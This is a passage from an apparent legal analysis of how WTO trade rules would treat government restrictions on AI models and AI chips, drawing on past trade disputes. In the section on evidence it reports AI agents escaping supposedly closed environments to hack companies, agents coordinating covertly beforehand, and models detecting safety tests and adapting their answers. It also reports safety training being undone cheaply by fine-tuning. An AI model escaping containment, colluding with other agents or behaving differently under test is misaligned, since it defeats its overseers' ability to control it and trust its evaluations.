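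The panel objected to the range of probabilities Australia used for almost impossible events, because Australia had not justified a chance as high as one in a million per apple. *Australian ban on New Zealand apples ruled WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2010) reports that the panel thought the method turned "the remotest of possibilities" into events that occurred with some frequency. The panel did not object to multiplying a small chance by a large number of apples, and it did not find that the import forecast was exaggerated.

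The WTO Appellate Body upheld this finding. It reasoned that when an assessment translates words into numbers, the match must be objective, or the error carries through to the final result. It also noted that the same numerical range gives very different results for a product that arrives in huge numbers than for one that arrives in modest numbers. Australia argued that its experts' judgements at each intermediate step only had to fall within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. The Appellate Body rejected this too, and held that a panel may check the reasoning behind expert judgements as closely as any other reasoning.

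The panel also criticised treating every value in the range as equally likely. One of its experts suggested a triangular distribution, which gives more weight to the most likely value. If the most likely value is zero, the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 in a million, and the number of transfers a year in the table falls from three to two. The upper limit therefore mattered much more than the shape of the distribution. Powell (2013) notes that panels have struggled to decide what makes a risk negligible ever since the hormones case.

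Others think the tribunals went too far. Schropp (2012) argues that risk assessors make some subjective trade-offs that outsiders cannot review, and proposes changes to the standard. *Science in the process of risk regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues that the tests for low and negligible risks can sometimes take away a member's right to choose its level of protection. These objections are strongest where data are scarce, as they would be for an AI catastrophe. However, if a panel could not examine expert judgements, a government could justify almost any ban by choosing a suitable risk estimate.

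Estimating the danger of an AI model would involve a similar calculation. Suppose testers said that each request to a model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing usable help with a weapon. Over a billion requests, the expected number of dangerous answers would be 1,000. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected number would be one. A panel following the apples ruling would accept the arithmetic but ask why the testers chose one in a million rather than one in a billion, and "we cannot rule it out" would not be an adequate answer.

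New Zealand won only in part. It had proposed limiting imports to mature apples without symptoms, and the panel accepted this as an alternative that might be safe enough. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding because, under the SPS Agreement, a complainant must prove that its alternative would achieve the importing country's level of protection. Doubts about that country's risk assessment are not enough. The Appellate Body could not complete the analysis itself.

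### The risks of not acting

Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement limits how far technical regulations may restrict trade, taking account of "the risks non-fulfilment would create". In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body said panels should consider the nature of those risks and how grave the consequences would be if the regulation's aim were not achieved. Of the provisions that could apply to AI, this one's wording most clearly allows panels to consider how severe a harm would be.

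The best-known application is *Australia–Plain Packaging*. From 2012, Australia required all tobacco products to be sold in drab packs without logos, to discourage smoking. Cuba, Honduras, Indonesia and the Dominican Republic complained. Nobody needed to prove that smoking kills, so the argument was about whether plain packs would reduce smoking. In its *Executive summary of Australia's appellee submission* (2018), Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) argued that the complainants had taken on the burden of proving "counter-intuitive propositions", in effect that the appearance of a pack could not influence smokers. The complainants had attacked the quality of studies that Australia carried out or relied on before the law took effect.

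The panel found in 2018 that the packaging rules, together with Australia's other tobacco measures, contributed to reducing smoking. It considered the consequences of failing to reduce smoking particularly grave. The complainants proposed alternatives, including higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, but did not prove that these would reduce smoking as much while restricting trade less. The Appellate Body upheld the outcome in 2020, although it faulted part of the panel's reasoning about the alternatives.

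A complainant against an AI restriction would likewise have to prove that a less restrictive rule would reduce the danger just as much, taking into account how bad a failure would be. The precedent helps less with whether the danger exists, because the panel could treat the harm from smoking as known and did not have to decide how to weigh an enormous harm that may never happen.

### Does extreme severity lower the proof required?

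No ruling has decided this. The question has two parts, and tribunals have come closer to answering one than the other.

Severity can affect how much risk a government accepts. Australia's apple assessment, for example, used tables that combined the yearly likelihood of an outbreak with its consequences, and the government acted on any risk above "very low". One can work out from those tables how likely an outbreak of a given severity had to be before the government would act.

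| Consequences of an outbreak | Yearly likelihood above which Australia would act |
|---|---|
| negligible or very low | none, however likely |
| low | 30 per cent |
| moderate | 5 per cent |
| high | 0.1 per cent |
| extreme | one in a million |

The system called for action at a likelihood 300,000 times lower for extreme consequences than for low ones. New Zealand challenged the numbers that went into it, but the tribunals did not fault the idea that worse consequences justify action at lower probabilities. Since members may choose zero risk, it would be hard to object to a government that refused to accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of mass death.

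It is much less clear whether a government also needs less evidence for its estimate of the likelihood when the harm is severe. The best support is the hormones ruling, in which the WTO Appellate Body said that a government may act on a divergent scientific opinion "especially where the risk involved is life-threatening". This suggests that a panel should accept thinner evidence when lives are at stake. But the same sentence also describes the risk as one that people perceive as a "clear and imminent threat", and a complainant would say that a future AI catastrophe is neither clear nor imminent. The defendant could reply with the passage on prudence in the face of irreversible harm, which does not require a clear or imminent threat.

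The outcomes of the cases suggest that tribunals do not accept weaker risk assessments when the potential harm is severe. The harm in the hormones dispute was cancer, but this did not make up for the weak basis of Lucier's estimate. In the apples dispute, two of the panel's experts said that the consequences of fire blight could be rated high, but the WTO Appellate Body still found the assessment invalid. It said that a panel had to check whether the reasoning was objective and coherent, not whether the rating was right.

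With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, before counting future generations. A government could argue that this is many times the toll implied by Lucier's estimate, and that requiring equally good studies of an event that can happen only once would rule out protection against the worst harms. The complainant would answer that the 8,000 figure is only as reliable as the one-in-a-million estimate behind it. If a large enough harm could make up for missing evidence, a government could justify any restriction by naming a worse disaster, and the rule against acting on theoretical doubt would have no effect.

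A panel could take a middle course by reading the rulings together. It could require some evidence for each step towards the catastrophe, accept minority views and estimates given in words rather than numbers, and let the government decide how much risk to accept. A government could then lawfully refuse to accept even a one-in-a-million risk, but it could still lose its case if it had not shown that the risk was at least that high.

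## Could a government prove that its AI restriction is necessary to reduce the risk?

Under GATT Article XX(b), the exception for protecting human life, a government decides how much risk to accept, but it must prove that the danger exists and that its measure reduces that danger. A government defending an AI restriction in late 2026 could cite real incidents as well as predictions, but most of its evidence would be about what models can do rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

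### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

Test results would be the strongest evidence, because they concern a particular model and other testers can repeat them. The news feed *AI safety*, from AIAIAI.FYI, reports that models from the American developer OpenAI passed what it calls the hardest British cybersecurity test. Results like this avoid a problem the EU had in the beef hormones case, where its cancer studies did not examine the meat it had banned.

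According to the same feed, OpenAI found that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A complainant could argue that this makes the tests unreliable. The government could reply that if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it is probably more dangerous than its scores indicate.

Evidence from real incidents is nearly as strong. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and from Anthropic, another American developer, hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and that OpenAI's agents had communicated with each other beforehand. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford,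 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. A panel could rely on the breaches that the companies have disclosed, but would probably give the lawsuit's other allegations little weight until a court has ruled.

The breaches show that models can get out of a closed environment, which is one step in the scenario where a model escapes human control, but they do not prove the later steps. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four of Anthropic's own cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The assessment found no attempt at concealment. A complainant would call this a configuration error and add that breaking into computers is far short of mass death.

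For a general account of the danger, the government would turn to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote to inform policymakers. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article on the scientist who leads the Report, lists a greater threat of new biological weapons and growing use of AI in real cyberattacks among the points the experts treat as established. The experts also conclude that no combination of current methods eliminates AI failures.

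Experts are much less sure about loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that expert views on its likelihood vary widely, although current systems may show early signs of the abilities it would require. According to Computer Weekly, the Report concludes that systems cannot yet cause loss of control and that there is too little evidence to say when or how they might. Experts also lack systematic data on how common and severe malicious use is.

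Both sides would therefore quote the Report. In the asbestos dispute, international health bodies had agreed for twenty years that the product caused cancer, whereas the nearest equivalent for AI records a disagreement. The government could point out that the Report appeared before the July breaches. But the Report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes, so it does not help the government show that a ban is the right response.

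Forecasts and theoretical arguments are the weakest evidence. More than a third of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A panel would notice that the question concerned AI in general and that most current models did not exist then. The theory is that an advanced system might resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve its goal, or might copy itself across many computers. On its own, this theory is close to the "theoretical uncertainty" that was not enough in the hormones case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject for further research. A complainant would cite this to argue that nobody yet knows how to estimate the risk.

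### Is there a duty to act, or only a right?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which in their view has spread from environmental law to public health and new technologies and is now a general principle of international law. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Their best authorities are opinions of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whose seabed chamber in 2011 required states to take precautions wherever there were "plausible indications of potential risks".

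Those opinions concerned the sea, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact meaning is unclear. In the 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, the WTO panel found that lawyers were still debating whether it was a general principle.

The asbestos ruling supports a right to regulate much more readily than a duty to do so. Under the ruling, a government "may" rely on a respected minority opinion and is "not obliged" to follow the majority, so France would not have broken it by leaving asbestos on sale. Druzin and colleagues cite the case for the weaker version of the precautionary principle, in which precaution justifies restrictions but does not require them. Article XX likewise excuses measures without requiring any.

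Even if governments have a duty of precaution, it would not help much before a WTO panel. It would support the importance of the government's aim, which few complainants would deny, but it would not be evidence that a ban works. The government would also still bear its burden of proof, since the International Court of Justice held in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills that a precautionary approach does not reverse that burden. The Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, refers only to "cost-effective measures", so a government fulfilling the duty would still have to compare its ban with cheaper options.

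### What can one country's ban achieve?

The closest precedent is *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry disease. The EU complained that the panel should have calculated how many waste tyres the ban would prevent.

The WTO Appellate Body held that a panel may assess a measure's contribution to its goal in words instead of figures. The panel had assessed Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres by testing a chain of hypotheses. Without the imports, drivers would buy new tyres, which last longer, or tyres retreaded in Brazil. Brazilian firms had the capacity to retread used tyres, and at least some used Brazilian tyres were suitable. Since there was evidence for each hypothesis, the panel could conclude that the ban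 would reduce waste. The Appellate Body remarked that numerical estimates would have strengthened this reasoning.

In Brazil – Retreaded Tyres, the WTO Appellate Body held that a ban must be likely to make a "material contribution" to its goal, though the benefits may take years to appear, as with measures against climate change. Brazil had argued that, because it wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible, a ban could be necessary even if it contributed only marginally. The Appellate Body rejected that argument. A government that aims for zero risk from AI would therefore still have to show that its ban is likely to contribute materially to that goal.

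For measure C, the ban on a foreign model, the hypotheses might be these:

- the model gives attackers more help than the models that stay available;
- the ban stops people who would misuse the model, as well as law-abiding customers;
- those people cannot find an equally capable substitute;
- enough of the danger comes from users inside the country to make the ban worthwhile.

The third hypothesis is hard to prove if open-weight models are available elsewhere. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access may move the risk instead of reducing it. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. A ban could push users from a service monitored for misuse to downloaded models without that oversight.

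Some of this evidence has little to do with catastrophes. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Office workers may evade a ban easily, but that does not mean a terrorist could find an equally dangerous model. The ban's contribution depends on whether any open-weight model already has the capability that led to it. If one does, banning a single closed model contributes almost nothing. Otherwise, the ban keeps the capability from local users until an open model catches up, and the government would have to argue that this delay is a material contribution, a question no ruling has decided.

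Measure A, the export licence for chips, may contribute more to reducing the risk because a few economies supply most of the chips. Gomes mentions an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of advanced chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is about 0.3 per cent of the estimated AI chip market in 2023, so this case does not show that export licences fail. A complainant would have better evidence in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on its access to chips.

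The tyre ruling suggests that a government should present its ban as part of a wider policy. Besides the challenged ban, Brazil banned imports of used tyres and made manufacturers and importers dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones they sold. The WTO Appellate Body found that the challenged ban was likely to make a material contribution as a key element of this strategy. An AI ban would be easier to defend alongside rules for domestic developers. Several countries might also adopt the same ban together, although no ruling has decided whether one of them could count the effect of the others' measures.

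Brazil still lost under the chapeau. It had exempted tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. The Appellate Body held that complying with that ruling was unrelated to the risks of waste tyres, so it could not justify the discrimination. An AI ban that exempted allies would face the same difficulty, even if a separate trade agreement required the exemption.

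### Which alternatives would a complainant propose?

| Alternative | Complainant's argument | Government's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | admits every model that passes | models may recognise tests and hide dangerous abilities |
| Licensing with conditions | keeps trade open to developers who accept inspection and report incidents | nobody can enforce conditions on weights that users have already downloaded |
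| Staged access | lets trusted users start while officials test the model | postpones the danger and does not remove it |
| Safeguards such as filters and monitoring | cheap, and developers already use them | users can remove or evade them |

A government would struggle to dismiss staged access as a theoretical alternative. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026. A complainant could ask why a government needs a permanent ban if a temporary limit gives it time to find out how dangerous a model is.

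Safeguards are easier to criticise because they can be removed. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They did this to an open model and also to a closed one, through a service that lets customers adapt it. A developer can withdraw that service but not downloaded weights, so safeguards are a stronger alternative to banning a hosted model than to banning an open-weight one.

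The number of companies publishing safety frameworks for frontier AI more than doubled in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025). A complainant would use this to show that safeguards are available, and the government would reply that the frameworks are voluntary and companies can abandon them.

The tyre ruling helps a government that already uses these tools. The EU had proposed that Brazil encourage domestic retreading and collect more waste tyres, but Brazil was already doing both. The WTO Appellate Body held that these measures complemented the ban and could not replace it. It rejected other proposals, such as landfill and incineration, because they dealt with tyres that were already waste and either carried their own risks or could handle only limited numbers.

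A government that already tests models, requires filters and makes developers report incidents could argue in the same way that its ban adds to these measures. Gomes gives this argument some support by mapping five threats from open-weight models to controls on hardware, software, institutions and legal liability, and finding that no single type of control covers every threat. A government that has banned a foreign model without trying any other control would be much easier to challenge, because the complainant could propose all of these controls as alternatives.

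### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government bans a foreign AI model to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, and the ban blocks 10 billion dollars of trade a year. The government says the ban cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The complainant proposes compulsory testing and filters instead, which it says would cut the chance to 0.92 per cent at a tenth of the trade cost.

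| | Yearly chance | Chance over ten years | Expected deaths a year | Trade lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1% | 9.6% | 1,000,000 | none |
| Testing and filters | 0.92% | 8.8% | 920,000 | $1 billion |
| Ban | 0.9% | 8.6% | 900,000 | $10 billion |

A panel would first ask where the 1 per cent came from. If it came from a survey of experts, it covers the risk from all AI, and the government would have to say how much of that risk comes from the banned model. A ban cannot remove more risk than the banned model causes. A claimed fall of 0.1 percentage points therefore implies that access to this model inside one country accounts for at least a tenth of the world's risk of an AI catastrophe, a share that few models could plausibly reach.

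To support the 0.9 per cent figure, the government would need a chain of tested hypotheses like Brazil's. The figure might be easier to defend as a proportion, since experts who disagree about whether the yearly chance is 0.1 or 5 per cent could still agree that a ban removes a tenth of it. The government would then have to persuade the panel that a tenth is a material contribution. No ruling sets a minimum contribution, and the importance of preventing mass death would help the government's case.

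The panel would only then compare the ban with the alternative, which achieves four-fifths of the reduction in risk. The alternative must achieve the government's chosen level of protection, so restricting trade less would not make up for falling short of it. If the government had chosen a yearly risk of no more than 0.9 per cent, the alternative would fail. If the law aimed only for a yearly risk below 1 per cent, the alternative would be good enough and the ban would not be necessary.

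The government would therefore have a reason to name 0.9 per cent as its target after the dispute began, but a panel would be suspicious of a target that matched the ban's effect. A government could instead aim for the lowest possible risk, as Brazil did, but the complainant would then ask why it still allows the domestic models that contribute to the remaining 0.9 per cent.

The gap between 0.92 and 0.9 per cent is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. If the panel could not tell the two figures apart, the government would probably lose under Article XX(b), which requires it to show that the alternative falls short. Under the TBT Agreement, where the complainant has the burden of proof, the same doubt would help the government.

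The trade saving bears on whether the alternative is sufficiently less restrictive. Dawar and Ronen (2016), in *How 'Necessary'?*, note that WTO rulings have found no significant difference between the tests under Article XX(b) and Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement. Article 5.6 requires an alternative to be significantly less trade-restrictive, and one with a tenth of the trade cost would easily meet this requirement.

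The government's best reply would be to compare expected deaths instead of percentages. On its figures, the ban prevents 20,000 more expected deaths a year than the alternative and blocks $9 billion more trade, or $450,000 of lost trade per death prevented. Most people would accept that price, but the calculation depends on estimates that the panel has already questioned.

### Can Article XX cover harm that starts abroad?

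An AI system built in one country could cause a catastrophe in others. Measure D, which restricts imports from countries with weak AI rules, assumes that a government may use access to its market to reduce this danger.

Early trade panels would have rejected an AI restriction designed to change other countries' policies. *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality* (Vidigal and Donoghue, 2025) describes how the 1991 tuna panel refused to let each government impose its own conservation policies on others. A 1994 panel in a related dispute objected that the United States had used its embargo to force other countries to change their policies.

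In *US–Shrimp* (1998), the United States accepted shrimp only from countries that met its requirements for protecting sea turtles. The panel ruled that Article XX could not cover such measures. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling, reasoning that Article XX exists to cover such conditions on market access. It did not decide whether the exception had a territorial limit, because some of the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a "sufficient nexus" (connection) with them.

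The two panels on the EU's palm oil rules, in 2024 and 2025, held that a measure could be justified under Article XX even though most of the farming and emissions took place outside the EU, since this was not in itself an obstacle. Because climate change is global, the EU had a sufficient connection with emissions abroad. An AI catastrophe that could spread worldwide would give a government the same kind of connection, provided it could show that the danger would cross borders. The risk of a local accident at a foreign company would not be enough.

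The palm oil panels also reasoned that the EU was regulating its own demand for fuel, not farming in Indonesia. That reasoning fits Measure C well, because the government is deciding which models its own residents may use. It is a poor fit for Measure D because buying a toy from a country with weak AI laws does not usually pay for a dangerous model, whereas buying shrimp helped pay for the fishing that killed the turtles. The government would have to rely on economic pressure alone.

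Vidigal and Donoghue question whether equal treatment should be the only limit on such measures. If it were, countries with large markets could impose almost any rule on other countries so long as they applied it evenly. The article considers a ban on coercion as another possible limit. It also describes a different approach in the EU's agreement with Mercosur, which lets a party ask to rebalance trade benefits when a lawful measure by the other side seriously reduces them. Under a similar clause, a government that won a WTO case over measure D could still lose trade benefits because of it.

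### Can an export ban protect people abroad?

Measures A and B, the licences for exporting chips and for foreign access to a model, restrict foreign buyers. Article XX(b) does not specify whose life a measure must protect. Even the 1994 tuna panel accepted that Article XX could cover some things outside a government's territory, because the article allows bans on goods made by prisoners abroad.

However, the palm oil reasoning does not apply well to exports, because an export restriction limits what foreigners may have rather than what a government's own people may buy. The buyer's government could reply that it has the right to choose its own level of protection and accepts the risk. That would be a good answer if the danger were confined to its own territory, but a poor one if the danger were global, since no country can accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the others. The exporting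 government would therefore do better to argue that it is protecting its own people from what foreigners might build.

China defended limits on its exports of certain raw materials partly under Article XX(b), arguing that they cut pollution at home. A panel rejected this argument in 2011 because China had not shown that the limits reduced pollution. The chip-exporting government would have a similar problem, because its own companies could buy the same chips and train the same models.

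The government could answer that its inspectors can visit data centres at home but not abroad. The complainant would propose selling chips only to buyers who accept foreign inspectors, or fitting chips with hardware that verifies their location and records large training runs. Gomes describes such mechanisms but notes that it would be hard to operate them at scale and to deal with older chips that lack them. The government could reject them as merely theoretical while they remain unproven, but it would have trouble defending a refusal to sell once they worked and a buyer had agreed to use them.

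## Who decides whether a security claim is justified?

The main difficulty in defending an AI restriction under GATT Article XX is proving that it is necessary. The security exception in Article XXI(b) seems to remove this requirement, because it covers any action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Russia and the United States have argued that the clause is self-judging, meaning that only the state invoking it can decide whether it applies. Panels reviewed security claims in disputes decided in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and none accepted this argument.

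### Three readings of one phrase

Article XXI(b) covers only action that falls under one of its three headings: nuclear materials, military supply, and war or another emergency in international relations. The panel that heard Ukraine's complaint against Russia, in a report titled the WTO's *Russia* (2019), saw three possible meanings in the words "which it considers":

- the member decides only whether its measure is necessary;
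- the member also decides what its essential security interests are;
- the member decides both of these things and whether one of the listed circumstances exists.

On the last reading, a government could declare an emergency and nobody could check whether one existed. The panel agreed that the grammar allows all three readings. It rejected the widest one because the listed circumstances limit the member's discretion, and a limit has no effect if the member alone decides whether it applies. It added that a tribunal can establish whether a war is going on and whether a government acted during it.

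The United States reads the clause as leaving the whole judgement to the member. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, written for a later dispute over steel tariffs, argues that "taken in time of" describes the action, not the security interests. On this reading, the clause preserves a member's right to take whatever action it considers necessary during an emergency. That is a fair reading of the grammar, but it does not settle who decides whether there is an emergency.

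### What the drafters wanted in 1946 and 1947

The GATT grew out of an American plan for an International Trade Organization, whose charter never took effect. The first American draft, of September 1946, put the general and security exceptions in a single list. It also provided for the International Court of Justice to hear certain legal disputes about the security items. In the version drafted in New York in early 1947, the ban on arbitrary discrimination that is now the chapeau of Article XX also applied to security measures. That list did not include the words "it considers".

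In May 1947 the United States proposed moving the security items, without the chapeau, to the end of the charter so that they would apply to all of it. The American delegation then argued about how much freedom the new clause should give members. Minutes that the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde studied in the US archives show that the War Department's representative wanted each member to interpret the exception for itself, without recourse to the charter's dispute procedure. Others feared that foreign governments would abuse such a clause. One delegate thought it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let a pretext of national security excuse any breach.

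The opponents of a self-judging clause won the delegation's vote. Their draft of 4 July let a member judge whether its action was necessary, but omitted wording that would also have let the member judge whether the action related to one of the listed subjects.

Three weeks later in Geneva, the Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was. He suggested that a country might call the unsigned peace treaties an emergency to justify protecting its farmers. The American delegate replied that an exception for every measure relating to security would permit "anything under the sun". The United States was thinking mainly of the two years before it entered the Second World War, when it was not at war but kept its imports and exports under rigid control. He said the clause had to allow genuine security measures without covering those that "really have a commercial purpose".

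The Australian delegate asked whether the dispute procedure would still apply to the security clause. The American delegate said that it would, although nobody could accuse a member of violating the charter if it acted within the exception. The delegate added that a member harmed by such an action could still seek some kind of redress. Australia accepted this answer and dropped its reservation.

This history supports the panel's reading better than the American one, because the United States considered a self-judging clause and rejected it. It is not conclusive, because the minutes record one delegation's private argument, the other governments never voted on it, and the drafters deleted the provision for sending security questions to the International Court of Justice. The panel used the history only to confirm a conclusion it had already drawn from the text.

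Governments' later behaviour gives mixed evidence. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences favoured countries in the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe, when goods were scarce or had military significance. The GATT's members voted 17 to 1 in favour of the United States. The American scheme is the closest historical parallel to measure A, the export licence for chips. In 1975 Sweden invoked the spirit of Article XXI to justify a quota on imported shoes, arguing that a country needs shoemakers in a crisis.

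The WTO panel surveyed such episodes and found no common understanding of the clause, though governments had mostly invoked it during armed conflicts or acute crises. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article that covers many of the same cases, concludes that they do not show the clause to be entirely self-judging. A paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, attributes the long period with few disputes over the clause to restraint, since governments preferred not to test its limits.

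### Ukraine's complaint against Russia

Ukraine used to send goods across Russia by road and rail to Central Asia. In 2014 Russia restricted the route through Belarus for some animal and plant products. From January 2016 it made all Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan enter from Belarus instead of crossing the Russian-Ukrainian border, and required seals and registration cards. In July 2016 it extended the rule to cargo for Kyrgyzstan. It also banned transit to the two countries of any goods subject to import duty and foods covered by its sanctions. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could request an exemption, but according to Ukraine, Russia had never granted one.

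Russia did not try to show that it had complied with GATT Article V, which guarantees freedom of transit. It said that an emergency had arisen in 2014 and that only Russia could decide what its security required. It argued that the panel should only record that Russia had invoked Article XXI.

Russia was reluctant even to name the emergency. At the panel's second meeting, it posed a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour has unrest near their shared border and loses control of the border. Refugees cross it, and the neighbour imposes sanctions that the United Nations has not authorised. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a document Ukraine had written for a routine WTO review, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in eastern Ukraine.

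As a third party, the United States supported Russia's reading. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging what a country considers essential to its security. Singapore thought even the existence of an emergency was "inherently subjective", and that a panel should check only that a government had not acted capriciously. Brazil and Australia wanted the member invoking the exception to judge necessity, but thought a panel could review other parts of the claim. Ukraine argued that panels should also interpret "essential security interests".

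### How the panel divided the clause

| Question | Who decides | How strict is the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | the panel | an objective finding of fact |
| Did the member act during it? | the panel | an objective finding of fact |
| What are the member's essential security interests? | the member | it must state them in good faith, with enough detail to show that they are genuine |
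| Does the measure protect those interests? | the member, subject to a check by the panel | the connection must not be implausible |
| Is the measure necessary? | the member | none |

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic disputes do not qualify unless they give rise to military and defence interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order. The panel based this limit partly on the neighbouring items in the exception, which cover nuclear materials and arms.

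The panel said that essential security interests relate to the "quintessential functions of the state", such as protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. Preventing mass death would fit that description, even if an emergency is hard to show. A member may generally define these interests for itself, because threats vary with circumstances. But every state must perform its treaties in good faith, so a government may not take a trade interest it has promised to protect and call it a security interest.

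The further a situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more precisely a government must state which security interests are at stake. A government that cited a feared AI catastrophe in peacetime would therefore have to state its interests more precisely than Russia did.

The final check is much weaker than the necessity test. The panel asks only whether the measure is so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe the government adopted it to protect its security. It does not measure how much the restriction helps or compare it with a less restrictive alternative. Article XXI has no chapeau, so exempting allies would not by itself defeat a security claim, whereas a similar exemption led Brazil to lose its case over retreaded tyres.

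The panel also reversed the usual order by considering the exception before asking whether Russia had breached the ordinary rules. It reasoned that an emergency changes the circumstances so radically that those rules are the wrong starting point. It examined the transit rules only in case its decision was appealed, and found that Ukraine would have made a good initial case against Russia's measures under Article V had Russia adopted them in normal times.

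### Why Russia won

The panel readily found that there was an emergency, relying on a 2014 United Nations General Assembly resolution about Ukraine's territorial integrity, a 2016 resolution that recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and the sanctions that several countries had imposed on Russia. It refused to consider who was responsible, so a member can rely on an emergency that it caused. Maruyama and Wolff (2023), in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, call this a particularly heinous departure from the purposes of international obligations when the member is an invader.

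Russia never said directly which interests it was protecting. The panel called Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory" because a conflict on a country's border makes those interests fairly obvious.

Ukraine argued that Russia's real motive was commercial. The first of the 2016 restrictions, the detour through Belarus, took effect on the day Ukraine and the EU began applying their free trade agreement, which Ukraine had chosen over joining Russia's economic union. The panel thought this was only part of the explanation. It linked Ukraine's choice of the EU to the change of government in Kyiv in early 2014, the collapse in relations and the sanctions that followed. It therefore found that the restrictions were not "so remote from, or unrelated to, the 2014 emergency" that a security motive was implausible, and that it was for Russia to decide whether they were necessary.

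The article *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) calls the panel's plausibility check circular and argues that the transit limits deserved stricter scrutiny. The criticism has force because the panel showed that the restrictions arose from the conflict but never explained how sending a lorry to Kazakhstan through Belarus made Russia safer. A government defending an AI restriction would welcome such a lenient check, but it would first have to prove one of the listed circumstances.

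Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report in April 2019. The United States called it seriously flawed and complained that the panel had made arguments on Russia's behalf.

### Saudi Arabia and the pirated football matches

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several neighbours severed relations with Qatar. The Qatari company beIN then held exclusive regional rights to broadcast a range of sports, according to WITA, a Washington trade association. A pirate service called beoutQ copied beIN's channels, put its own logo over beIN's and ran only seconds behind. Qatar complained to the WTO under the TRIPS Agreement. In a declaration to the panel, beIN counted 33,488 pirated sporting events and 3,447 television episodes since March 2018. The panel treated two kinds of Saudi conduct separately in its report, which the WTO published in June 2020.

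Every Saudi law firm that beIN approached had refused to act for it against the pirates. The panel saw no plausible explanation except government pressure, and it found a breach of the duty to give owners of intellectual property access to the courts. Saudi Arabia had also failed to prosecute anyone over beoutQ, although rights holders had sent it detailed evidence, and its authorities had promoted public screenings of pirated broadcasts of the 2018 World Cup. The panel found a second breach because having a criminal law is not enough if the authorities never apply it.

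Saudi Arabia invoked the TRIPS security clause for both. The panel applied the test from the Russian case. *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020), a blog post, notes that the panel did so mainly because both parties and most third parties accepted the test and the two clauses use the same words. The panel treated the severing of relations as an emergency. Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism, which it accused Qatar of supporting.

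The panel accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client could plausibly be part of a policy of ending all contact with Qatar. But it could see no connection between tolerating the piracy and protecting the country. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries. As the Iraqi broadcaster Al-Ghadeer TV reported, Saudi Arabia could block Qatar's broadcaster from hiring lawyers but had to act against the piracy. Saudi Arabia appealed, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

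So the plausibility check excludes some measures. By analogy, a government in a comparable emergency could probably refuse to sell AI chips to a hostile country's developers, but it could hardly cite security to justify letting its own companies pirate those developers' software.

### The American defeats of 2022

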